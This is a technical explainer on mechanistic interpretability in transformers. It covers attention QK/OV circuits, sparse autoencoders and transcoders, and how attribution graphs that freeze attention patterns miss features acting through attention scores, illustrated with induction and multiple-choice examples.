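# Attributing attention patterns in the feature circuits of language models

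## Attention heads, sparse features and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what a neural network does by describing its internal computations. For language models, one common form of explanation is the feature circuit, a graph whose nodes are readable features, such as "this word is a first name", and whose links show how strongly one feature drives another on the way to the model's output. Nearly all language models are transformers, which move information from one word to another by a mechanism called attention. The best-known feature circuits show what information attention moved, but they don't explain why it moved information from those particular words. Attributing an attention pattern means explaining this too, in terms of the same features.

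### Inside a transformer

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of numbers for each one. It then keeps a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its output back to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. At the end, the model converts the vector at the last position into a logit, or raw score, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

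Two kinds of layer alternate. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one round of them as two additions to the stream x at a given position:

x_mid = x + (the sum of the outputs of all attention heads)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It maps each position's vector to a larger set of hidden units called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and maps the result back to the original size. Only attention layers let one position affect another.

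In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied toy models with one or two attention layers and no MLP layers. They called leaving out the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, a major weakness of their work. But it let them write out exactly what an attention head does, and their formulas also apply to full-size models.

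### What one head computes

An attention layer contains several heads, which run in parallel and add their outputs to the stream independently. Take one head at position q, the query position. It can draw on any position k up to and including q, and each of these is a key position. The head first computes an attention score for every k:

s(q, k) = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

Here x_q and x_k are the residual vectors at the two positions, and W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K is the product of the learned query and key weight matrices. Implementations keep the two matrices separate because that takes much less computation, and they usually divide the score by a constant. The formula is bilinear: it is linear in either vector when the other stays fixed. So if x_k is a sum of two parts, the score is also a sum of two parts, one from each part of x_k.

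A softmax then turns the scores into the attention pattern:

A(q, k) = exp(s(q, k)) / Σ_j exp(s(q, j))

The weights for each query position are positive and add up to one, so a larger weight at one position leaves less for the others. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 at three positions, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the third score rises to 2, the first weight falls to about 0.42, although the first score is unchanged.

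In the last step the head copies information from the key positions in proportion to these weights:

output(q) = Σ_k A(q, k) W_OV x_k

W_OV is also a product of two learned matrices, the value weights and the output weights (W_OV = W_O W_V). Elhage and colleagues introduced the split of a head into a QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and an OV circuit, which determines what it copies from there. Much of the algebra was implicit in earlier papers, and they saw their contribution as using it to reverse engineer models.

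"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes a type of error in one-layer models that shows how separate a head's QK and OV circuits are. If a head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at", it must also raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at". The QK circuit depends only on "keep" and the current word, and the OV circuit depends only on "keep" and the word to predict, so no part of the head depends on all three.

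An attention pattern shows where a head attends but not why. A weight of 0.9 on a noun could reflect a match in meaning, a match in grammatical number, the noun's position, or just low scores everywhere else. The pattern can also mislead about how much the head copies. When nothing in the text matches, heads often attend to a default position, such as the first token, and the vector they copy from there is small. Elhage and colleagues therefore also plotted patterns scaled by the size of the copied vector. This helps with the OV half of the problem but not the QK half, because explaining a high score requires knowing what x_q and x_k contained.

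Rotary position embeddings, which many current models use, complicate attribution because they alter the query and key maps according to each token's position. Attention scores in these models carry positional information that is not in the residual stream, as Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

### From neurons to sparse features

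Early interpretability work on image models looked for meaningful parts in individual neurons, but many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The leading explanation has been superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated in small networks that had to store, for example, five features in two dimensions. If each feature is rarely active, a network can give every feature its own direction, even though the directions overlap, because two features seldom occur together and interfere. A single coordinate then takes part in many features, so its value alone reveals little. Features are therefore defined as directions, or linear combinations of neurons, a definition already used in *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues.

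Researchers again dispute how badly this affects real neurons. Cammarata, who co-wrote that essay, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that superposition had been the wrong explanation for the classic cases. As a working hypothesis, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that zeroing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a related model raised its loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

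These results are strong evidence against the old view that neurons are hopeless, but they do not make explanations short. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) ran the zeroing test on 23 open models. For each token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

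The dispute matters less for attention than it might seem, because heads read the residual stream, which has no neurons. Rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so the stream's individual coordinates have no special status. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, holds that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream but not in the neurons. If that is right, we still need some other way to decompose x_q and x_k.

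The usual means is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second, separate network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activation vectors out of a few active features at a time. In the notation of Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, it splits an activation vector x as

x = Σ_i f_i(x) v_i + b + ε(x)

Each v_i is a feature's direction, f_i(x) is how active that feature is, b is a constant, and ε(x) is the error, the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. Training penalises both the error and the total activity, so that most f_i are zero on any given input. Marks and colleagues gave their SAEs 64 times as many features as the activation vector had dimensions, and the errors still accounted for between 1% and 15% of the variance.

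A transcoder has nearly the same architecture and a different target. It takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict that layer's *output*:

TC(x) = W_dec ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ MLP(x)

An SAE describes the model's state at one point, while a transcoder stands in for a step of computation. This difference matters when tracing how an early feature influences a later one across an MLP layer. With SAEs, the influence passes through thousands of nonlinear neurons and changes with every input. Dunefsky and colleagues showed that with transcoders, the direct influence at one position is the early feature's activation times a number that doesn't depend on the input: the dot product of the direction the early feature writes and the direction the later feature reads.

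The gain does not seem to make the features harder to interpret. In a blind rating of 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model, Dunefsky and colleagues found an interpretable pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features. Later work extended the idea to the cross-layer transcoder, whose features read at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder to replace every MLP layer of an 18-layer model, and the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of their test prompts. Both kinds of transcoder work within a single token position, and they replace MLP layers but leave the attention heads unchanged.

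### Circuits, and how to test them

A circuit is a small part of a model's computation that accounts for some behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it more formally as a sparse subgraph of the computational graph. Its nodes are individual units at particular token positions, and its edges are the causal influences between them. In a feature circuit, the units are SAE or transcoder features, usually with error nodes for whatever the features don't capture.

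Researchers find circuits by attribution, which measures how much one node contributed to another node or to the output on a given input. In the simplest case, the contribution is the source node's activation times the slope of the target with respect to that activation. For example, a feature with activation 3 and a connection of weight 0.5 contributes 1.5. These contributions add up exactly to the target's input when everything between the two nodes is linear, and are only approximate otherwise. This is why the standard method holds attention patterns constant.

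Researchers can check the approximation by ablation, rerunning the model with a node overwritten and observing how the output changes. Zero ablation sets the node to zero, which may push the model into a state it never normally enters. Mean ablation instead uses the node's average over a dataset. A related intervention swaps in the node's value from a contrasting input, such as "The teachers" for "The teacher", and measures the shift in the model's preference between "is" and "are".

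Two tests then apply to the circuit as a whole. Let m be a measure of performance, such as the difference between the logits of the right and the wrong verb. Then m(M) is the performance of the full model, m(C) is its performance with everything outside the circuit ablated, and m(∅) is its performance with everything ablated.

Faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit alone matches the model's behavior, and its ideal value is 1. Completeness uses the same fraction but ablates the circuit and keeps the rest of the model. If the circuit contains everything that matters, performance collapses and the score is 0.

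The second test is needed because a circuit can easily pass the first with parts missing. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced how GPT-2 small picks the right name to finish a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other. The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, or 13%. But when the researchers knocked out the main heads that copy the name, other heads copied it instead. These backup heads do little on an ordinary run, so a circuit without them could still look faithful. The paper's version of completeness was stricter than the fraction above. As *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes it, the circuit and the full model should still behave alike when the same random parts of the circuit are removed from both.

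The scores also depend heavily on the choice of units. On subject-verb agreement in a very small model, Marks and colleagues needed fewer than 100 feature nodes to explain most of the performance and around 1,500 neurons to explain half. They cautioned that this comparison favors feature circuits because each error node is a whole vector. Arora and colleagues later found that the gap also arose because Marks and colleagues had counted coordinates of the MLP layer's output as neurons. Using the hidden units instead made circuits about 100 times smaller on the same tasks in the larger Llama 3.1 8B. With a better attribution method, circuits of about 200 neurons scored close to perfect on both tests. That method, too, treats attention patterns as constants.

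### Induction heads

The standard example of a behaviour whose interesting step lies in the QK circuit is induction. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A comes up again, many models predict B:

[A][B] … [A] → [B]

After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the next word is likely to be "sat". Elhage and colleagues worked out how two-layer attention-only models make this prediction, which requires two heads in different layers.

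The first is a previous-token head. At B's position, it attends one step back to A and writes information about A into B's residual stream, effectively marking B as "preceded by A". The second is the induction head. When A occurs again, this head forms its query from the current token, A, and its W_QK matrix gives a high score to any key position marked as "preceded by A". The head therefore attends to B's position, and its OV circuit copies B and raises B's logit.

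The algebra is short. Write e_A and e_B for the vectors of the two tokens and P for the previous-token head's W_OV matrix. If that head attends fully to the preceding token, the residual vector at B is e_B + P e_A, leaving out other heads. The query vector at the second A contains e_A, so the induction head's score on B includes

e_Aᵀ W_QK e_B + e_Aᵀ W_QK P e_A

The first term compares A with B and does not help here. The second compares A with A, and it is large whenever W_QK P acts as a matching matrix, whatever token A is. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because an earlier head's output changes a later head's keys. K-composition requires more than one attention layer.

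The rule does not depend on which tokens A and B are, so the heads can also continue repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics are no help. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, used this behaviour to define induction heads, and examined 34 transformers with more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. They proposed that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to predict better as its context grows. They rate the evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but mainly correlational for large models. The two-head mechanism is the minimal version. Elhage and colleagues reported that two of the induction heads in their example model also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

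Kamath and colleagues give the example of Claude 3.5 Haiku completing "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The OV side is trivial, since a head attended to "Sally" and copied it, but why the head attended to that word rather than any other in the prompt still needs explaining. In the two-head mechanism, the first "Aunt" affects the output only by raising an attention score.

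## What is lost when an attribution graph holds attention fixed

Standard attribution graphs hold the prompt's attention pattern fixed so that contributions add up exactly. They therefore omit anything that works by raising an attention score, including the role of the first "Aunt" in the Aunt Sally prompt.

### Building the graph

Ameisen and colleagues build a separate graph for each prompt. They start from their replacement model, which has a cross-layer transcoder in place of the MLP layers. Its attention heads still recompute their scores from the residual vectors they receive, but a reconstruction error in one layer changes the input to the next, and the errors compound. The replacement model agrees with the original on only about half of the test prompts, which is not often enough for explaining one particular answer.

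A local replacement model matches the original model more closely because it uses a record of the original's internal activations on the prompt. At every layer and position, it adds back the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's version of it. This correction is not small, since even with the largest transcoders the average normalised error was about 11.5% on the 18-layer model and 21.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

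Next they replace each head's softmax with the attention weights that the head produced on this prompt. They also fix the normalisation denominators. Transformers usually divide the residual vector by a measure of its size before passing it to a layer. That size depends on everything in the vector, so if the denominators weren't fixed, each feature would alter the effect of all the others.

The local replacement model is built to reproduce every activation and logit of the original model on a given prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere.

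The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the errors, and the likeliest output tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

edge(s → t) = a_s · w(s → t)

w(s → t) = Σ_p r_tᵀ M_p d_s

Here a_s is the activation of s, d_s is the direction that s writes to the residual stream, and r_t is the direction that t reads. The sum runs over every path p from s to t, and M_p is the product of the steps along that path. A step up the residual stream at one position leaves the vector unchanged. A step through head h, from position k to position q, multiplies it by A_h(q, k) W_OV, using that head's own W_OV. (The formula leaves out the constant rescaling from normalisation. For a cross-layer feature, it also has to be summed over all the layers the feature writes to.)

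In the simplest case, one head connects the two features. The edge is 4 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 3 if s has an activation of 4, the head gives the position of s an attention weight of 0.5, and r_tᵀ W_OV d_s is 1.5.

The paths that make up an edge never run through a third feature, because the calculation also treats MLP outputs as constants. Influence through a third feature appears in the graph as a chain of edges. Distant layers can be connected by an enormous number of paths through heads, but one backward pass from t computes all of its incoming edges without listing those paths. As a result, each edge is a single total that doesn't show which heads carried the influence. Kamath and colleagues later addressed this gap.

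What makes these weights attractive is that they add up. Apart from constant bias terms, the input to t before its activation threshold is exactly the sum of its incoming edges:

h_t = Σ_s edge(s → t)

Error nodes are part of this sum. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any trace that reaches an error node stops there. Ameisen and colleagues describe a case where the model refused a malware request written in scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the refusal back through them.

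Freezing attention leaves a gap in the graph without marking it, whereas an error node shows where a gap is and how large it is. A graph could have no error nodes, with every sum exact, and still omit the influence that decided the answer.

### Why the pattern has to be constant

Consider what one head at position q contributes to a target t:

Σ_k A(q, k) · r_tᵀ W_OV x_k

If x_k is a sum of features, the second factor splits into one part per feature, but the first factor, A(q, k), doesn't, because the softmax makes it a nonlinear function of the features at q and at every key position. A feature at position k can therefore affect the target both by being copied and by changing how much the head copies, and the two effects multiply.

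In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues extended transcoder circuits from single positions to whole prompts. They treated the attention pattern as fixed and followed only the OV circuit, a practice they credit to Elhage and colleagues. They acknowledged that this would hide how features contribute to QK composition, but argued that the OV circuit alone is "extremely informative".

A circuit that holds attention fixed can still show what a feature detects, even though it does not explain how the attention heads found the earlier tokens. "Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits" gives an example. The researchers picked a feature in GPT-2 small at random and tried to work out what it responded to without reading any text that activated it. The circuit led back to semicolon features on the current token and, through the attention heads, to an opening bracket, a surname and a year on earlier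 tokens. The researchers guessed that the feature detected semicolons inside citations such as "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)", and the texts that activated it confirmed the guess.

A method can hold attention fixed while tracing contributions and still explain the attention scores in a separate step. In May 2024, Ge, Zhu and colleagues proposed a similar transcoder method that did this, in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. They traced contributions under fixed attention, picked out the heads that mattered, and then attributed those heads' scores to pairs of features.

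Ge and colleagues traced a feature in GPT-2 small on the sentence "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM." The feature is active on the second "Web" and promotes "M" as the next token. With attention fixed, one feature for the earlier "M" supplied 35% of the target's activation, and seven related features supplied another 33%, mostly through a single head in layer 5. This shows only that the model copied the "M". They then decomposed the head's attention score. Its main contributors were "Web" features at the current position, paired with features at the "M" that mean "the previous token is 'Web'". The features at the "M" came mainly from a previous-token head in layer 2. The decomposition thus recovered the two-head induction mechanism feature by feature, though on one sentence in a small model.

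When Ameisen and colleagues published their method in March 2025, they named both of these papers as the most closely related work. They described freezing attention as splitting the problem into explaining what a model does given its attention patterns and explaining why it attends where it does. Their graphs cover only the first part. They noted that attention scores could be attributed to pairs of features, but that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

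### A worked example

Suppose an attention head at the end of a prompt can attend to two earlier positions, with scores of 3 and 1. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Two features are active at the first position. The OV circuit copies one of them, a content feature, which would add 10 to the logit of the right answer if the head attended only to that position. The other, a matching feature, contributes 2 of the 3 points of attention score, but the head copies nothing from it. The second position adds nothing to the logit.

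The frozen graph gives the content feature an edge of 0.88 × 10 = 8.8 and the matching feature no edge. Removing the matching feature from the real model makes both scores 1 and both weights 0.5, so the head adds 5 to the logit instead of 8.8. The matching feature was therefore responsible for 3.8 points, even though it has no edge in the graph.

The same thing happens to the matching feature's partner at the query position, if it too acts only on the score. It also happens to any feature at the second position that raises the score there, which draws attention away from the first position.

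Better edge weights would not solve the problem if they still had to sum to the total effect. Removing the content feature lowers the head's contribution by 8.8, and removing the matching feature lowers it by 3.8. Removing both lowers it by 8.8, because where the head attends makes no difference once the content is gone. The separate effects sum to 12.6, which is more than the head contributed, so any division of the 8.8 between the two features would be a convention.

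Freezing attention avoids the choice by measuring only what each feature sent through the head, given where the head attended. The values 8.8 and 0 are correct for that measurement, but the 0 does not mean that the feature was irrelevant.

### Prompts on which the graphs failed

Ameisen and colleagues reported many cases in which holding attention fixed makes their attribution graphs "essentially useless", and they published examples.

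For the Aunt Sally prompt, the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku has direct edges from "Sally" features on the name to features that promote saying "Sally" and to the "Sally" logit. These edges show only that the model said "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier in the text. Elhage and colleagues explained more about induction in toy models in 2021, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method might be a regression in this respect.

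In principle, a frozen graph can hold part of the induction mechanism. The previous-token head copies information through an OV circuit, so the graph has an edge from "Aunt" to a feature at the next position meaning "preceded by 'Aunt'". But if that feature serves only as a key for a later head, no edge leads from it to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers prune the graph before reading it. They keep the nodes with the most influence on the output, typically about a tenth of them. A feature that acts only on attention scores has no measured influence, so it would be among the first removed.

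The World War II prompt shows the problem on a question whose answer is harder to guess. It asks in what year the war ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". In the graph, this answer comes from a feature that marks tokens following "(B)" and from a direct path from the token "B". The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. A model that picked "B" regardless of the dates could well produce a similar graph, because the letter would still have to move from the option to the answer.

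Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to fire on correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and showed through interventions that these were crucial. They suspected that the features steer attention towards the right option, but called this largely conjecture. Kamath and colleagues later explained both the multiple-choice prompt and the Aunt Sally prompt with pairs of features.

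Given the acronym prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". The attribution graph shows three paths to this output, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each through features for outputting that word's first letter in the right position. In the graph, "National" has almost no influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues hypothesise that the word works mainly by shaping attention patterns. Alternatively, the model may have little use for "National" because the prompt already supplies the "N". The graph is compatible with both explanations, and their perturbation experiments could not distinguish between them because those also held attention patterns fixed.

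This ambiguity is harder to spot than the other two failures. An explanation of "Sally" by "Sally" is clearly missing something, but a three-path circuit can look plausible enough that a reader may conclude the fourth word is irrelevant.

### How often attention is the crux

Ameisen and colleagues reply that many behaviours can be understood without explaining why heads attend where they do, and that they chose their case studies accordingly. When Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=", for example, heads bring information about the two numbers to the "=" sign. With attention frozen, the graph doesn't explain why the heads attend to those numbers, but this matters little for understanding how the model adds, because the addition happens afterwards. Some features combine a final 6 and a final 9 into a sum ending in 5, others estimate the total, and together they produce 95.

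The reply is fair, but it doesn't establish how common such behaviours are. Case studies chosen to avoid a weakness cannot measure how often it matters, and Ameisen and colleagues themselves suspect that attention is central to many kinds of prompts. The "National" example also shows that one can't always tell from the graph which kind of prompt one has.

Freezing also ties the graph to a single prompt. Transcoders provide input-independent connections within one token position, but the strength of a connection between positions includes A(q, k), which changes from prompt to prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to describe connections that hold across all prompts, which they call global weights, but their basic version left out everything that passes through attention. They point out that a separate set of weights could be computed for each head, but would be useful only with an explanation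 of what determines where the heads attend.

Dunefsky and colleagues used the OV circuit to study how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. From the weights alone, they computed which early features connect most strongly, through one layer-9 head, to the features that determine the year. Those early features responded to two-digit numbers, although only 100 of the model's more than 50,000 tokens are such numbers. So the head is well suited to passing on years. But we cannot tell from the OV weights why it attends to the year in the sentence rather than to "war".

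### Tools that inherited the restriction

Making most of these graphs once required a laboratory's private code. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library that changed this. The library runs the method of Ameisen and colleagues on open models of up to 14 billion parameters, and people who don't write code can use it through the website Neuronpedia.

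The library reproduces some of the earlier successes. The small model Gemma 2 (2B) answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and its graph contains an intermediate step for Texas. Hanna and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features found with a matching prompt about Oakland. The most likely answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

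The library also keeps attention fixed. Hanna and colleagues write that transcoder circuits "often fail to capture features relevant to attention", and in November 2025 they listed attribution from attention patterns as one of the functions still to be added. Until someone adds it, anyone who traces an induction prompt with the library can expect the same kind of graph as for the Aunt Sally prompt.

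In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) extended circuit-tracer to Gemma-3-4B-it, which converts a picture into 256 image tokens and processes them alongside the text. They adapted the graph because image tokens in this model can attend to one another in both directions, but otherwise used the same edge formula, with attention patterns and normalisation factors frozen.

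When attention is held fixed, the graph of a model that processes images can't explain why the model drew on one part of an image and not another. Yang and colleagues examine a case in which the model miscounts the fingers on a six-fingered hand. Their tracing suggests that general "hand" features strongly activate the circuit for "five" and outweigh the features for "six". A graph with fixed attention can show that competition. If the error began with heads that attended too little to the extra finger, the graph would show only the result.

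Yang and colleagues plot attention maps, but these come from the separate vision encoder and are used to label features. In discussing limitations, they say that the maps are hard to read, that the method requires a lot of computation, and that two-way attention may complicate it. They do not mention that the attention patterns are frozen.

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) apply the same construction to diffusion transformers, which generate an image by removing noise over several steps. In the layers they study, text and image have separate streams that interact only through shared attention. Their local replacement model fixes the attention weights and normalisation denominators and stores the transcoder errors, much as in a language model. Each graph explains one feature at one denoising step.

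These graphs have practical value. Image models often give an object its usual colour even when the prompt asks for another, such as a white stop sign. Across eight such prompts, suppressing the main colour feature gave the requested colour in 56% of images. Suppressing three more features chosen from a graph raised this to 82%. Choosing the three by how often they fire together with the main feature, which requires no graph, gave the requested colour in 77% of images, but it destroyed the object in 22% of images, compared with 14% when the features were chosen from a graph.

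Frozen attention matters more for another finding by Mazur and colleagues, who built graphs for 20 features at each of four denoising steps. The share of attribution coming from the text stream fell from 90% at the first step to 5% at the last, and the fraction of edges that cross between text and image fell from 15% to 2%. Every crossing edge includes attention weights as factors, so the decline could mean that heads attend less to the text as the image takes shape, that the text features have less information to send, or both. Mazur and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs show where information flows through attention, but not why the model attends there.

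## Why attention layers are harder to break into parts than MLP layers

Researchers freeze attention partly because they have no good way of taking it apart. They can split an MLP layer into features with a transcoder, but Luger, Kamath and colleagues write in *HeadVis* (2026) that they don't know how to do the same for an attention layer. They are looking for "attentional features", each of which would perform one understandable act of attending and copying, with only a few active at a time. Several properties of attention make these features hard to find.

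### Scores depend on pairs of features

The input to a transcoder feature, within one position, is a sum with one term for each active feature that feeds into it. An attention score has one term for each *pair* of features, because the query vector and the key vector are both sums. Leaving out constants and reconstruction errors,

s(q, k) = Σ_i Σ_j f_i(x_q) f_j(x_k) v_iᵀ W_QK v_j

Ameisen and colleagues found on the order of a hundred active features per token position. With 100 features at the query position and 100 at the key position, a single attention score has 100 × 100 = 10,000 terms, one for each pair of features. Each head computes a score for every query position paired with itself and each earlier position, which makes 1,000 × 1,001 / 2 = 500,500 scores for a prompt of 1,000 tokens. If a model has 288 heads (for example, 18 layers of 16), it computes about 144 million scores, with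 about 1.4 trillion terms in total. A list of the active features would need only 100 entries per token.

Most of these terms are presumably tiny, so a researcher can rank them and read only the largest, but the ranking holds for only one prompt. A general description of a head would have to cover every pair of features that could occur together. The dictionary that Luger and colleagues use has 10 million features, so each head has 100 trillion possible pairs.

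Pairs of features are also harder to reason about than single features, because the effect of a key-side feature depends on which features are active at the query position. A key-side feature meaning "preceded by 'Aunt'" might add 2 points to the attention score when the current token is "Aunt" and nothing when it is "Uncle". As with the content and matching features above, any division of the 2 points between the two features would be a convention.

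### A high score does not guarantee attention

The softmax makes positions compete, so only the differences between scores matter. For any two key positions k and j,

A(q, k) / A(q, j) = exp(s(q, k) − s(q, j))

Suppose a query-side feature interacts with something all tokens share and adds 5 to the score at every position. This term may be the largest in every score, but it has no effect on the attention pattern.

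How much a contribution matters also depends on the competition. Suppose a head can attend to two positions, and one pair of features adds 3 points to the score of the first. If the two positions would otherwise be level, the weight on the first rises from 0.50 to 0.95. If the first would otherwise be 6 points behind, its weight rises only from 0.002 to 0.05. A breakdown of the score shows the same 3 points in both cases. (Weights near 0 or 1 also barely respond to small changes in the scores, which causes trouble for methods based on gradients.)

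Explaining why a head attended to one position may require explaining why it did not attend to the others. Kamath and colleagues could compute the feature contributions at every position, including the negative ones, but had no automatic way to identify the inhibitory effects that mattered.

Keys almost always compete with a default position that the head attends to when nothing in the text matches. Researchers call such positions "sinks", and the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) links them to the rule that attention weights must add up to one even when no key is relevant. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) found that 60% of the attention in the open model Mistral-7B went to sinks on excerpts from four novels. The count is generous because it includes newlines, the first 64 positions of each excerpt, and any token that took more than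 5% of the attention in an excerpt.

Sinks absorb leftover attention, but their high scores also set a threshold that other positions have to exceed before the head copies much from them. When Oskin spread a head's sink attention evenly over the 64 most recent tokens, the model did worse than with the head switched off, at both layers tested.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that such a threshold is unavoidable for a task that requires a response at a trigger token and no response elsewhere. Any one-layer softmax model whose error on this task approaches zero must put nearly all its attention on a fixed sink at every non-trigger position. A model with ReLU in place of softmax can solve the task without a sink. The theorem doesn't extend to deep models, but the paper points to a similar head in Gemma 7B, which responds to apostrophes and otherwise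 attends to the first token. This head attends to the first token partly because there is no apostrophe, and a list of active feature pairs has no entry for an absent feature.

Luger and colleagues describe a more general possibility they call priority logic. A head can attend to A if A is present, and otherwise to B, by giving A a higher score. They don't know how often heads do this. So far they have studied one query token and one key token at a time, which cannot reveal logic that depends on competition among keys.

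### A head acts in many directions at once

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it acts on. A transcoder feature has rank 1 because it detects one direction and writes one direction. A head's W_QK and W_OV can each have a rank as high as the head dimension, which is 64 in Pythia-160M and 128 in Llama-3.1-8B. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies these two models.

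If W_QK had rank 1, the score would be one property of the query token multiplied by one property of the key token. Induction requires more than that, because each possible current token has to match a different kind of key. Kamath and colleagues give a small example. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sue". Two kinds of match contributed strongly to the attention scores, and the cross terms between them did not:

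| | Key side: token after "Mary" | Key side: name of aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| **Query side: "Mary"** | strong | weak |
| **Query side: name of aunt or uncle** | weak | strong |

In a rank-1 table, every entry is a number for its row multiplied by a number for its column. If both entries on one diagonal are strong, the other two can't both be weak. Here they are both weak, so the rank is at least 2. Kamath and colleagues call even this picture a dramatic oversimplification.

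Any rank-128 matrix can be written as a sum of 128 rank-1 matrices, but it is hard to find pieces that are interpretable and rarely active. In *Progress on Attention* (April 2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained rank-1 pairs of query and key features to reproduce a head's attention patterns. They couldn't match the patterns closely while keeping the number of active features well below the head dimension. However many features they allowed, about a thousand induction features contributed nearly all of the reconstruction. They suspected that a reasonable number of rank-1 features cannot model attention patterns, but they could not rule out a flaw in their training.

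He et al. ran into a similar limit when they trained a layer of thousands of small heads to imitate an ordinary attention layer. The imitation became much worse when they gave the small heads fewer dimensions for comparing queries with keys, particularly when they used fewer than the original heads had. They had wanted each small head to have rank 1 throughout, but ended up restricting only the OV circuits to rank 1.

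Some behaviours seem to occupy only a few dimensions. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds interpretable low-rank subspaces of queries and keys in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. One set concerns semantic categories, and the other concerns binding, or which items in a text belong together. So a head's matrices can have a high rank even when a particular behaviour uses only a few of their dimensions. But earlier work had already demonstrated both mechanisms, so they may be simpler than most of what heads do.

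The OV circuit raises the same problem of size. A head needs to copy along only one direction to predict "mind" after "keep … in", but along many to copy any word. If every attention behaviour were one of these two types, researchers could design parts in two sizes. To test this, Jermyn and colleagues grouped learned attention features by the heads that carried them. Features in the same group share an attention pattern but differ in what they copy, so the size of a group suggests how many directions one behaviour uses. The group sizes followed a smooth power law, with no sign of two separate populations.

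A decomposition may therefore need parts of many different ranks. Luger and colleagues think that most attentional features might have a rank between 2 and 6, and researchers have interpreted features in that range before. They also think some might need nearly the full head dimension, and researchers have little experience explaining features of such high rank.

### One head can do unrelated jobs

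HeadVis is an interactive tool for studying what an attention head does across ordinary text, rather than on one chosen task. It displays the head's attention patterns on many examples and splits individual attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. It also runs principal component analysis (PCA) on the head's queries, keys and outputs, which projects them onto the few directions in which they vary most. Luger and colleagues used HeadVis on heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku whose roles had seemed clear from earlier work.

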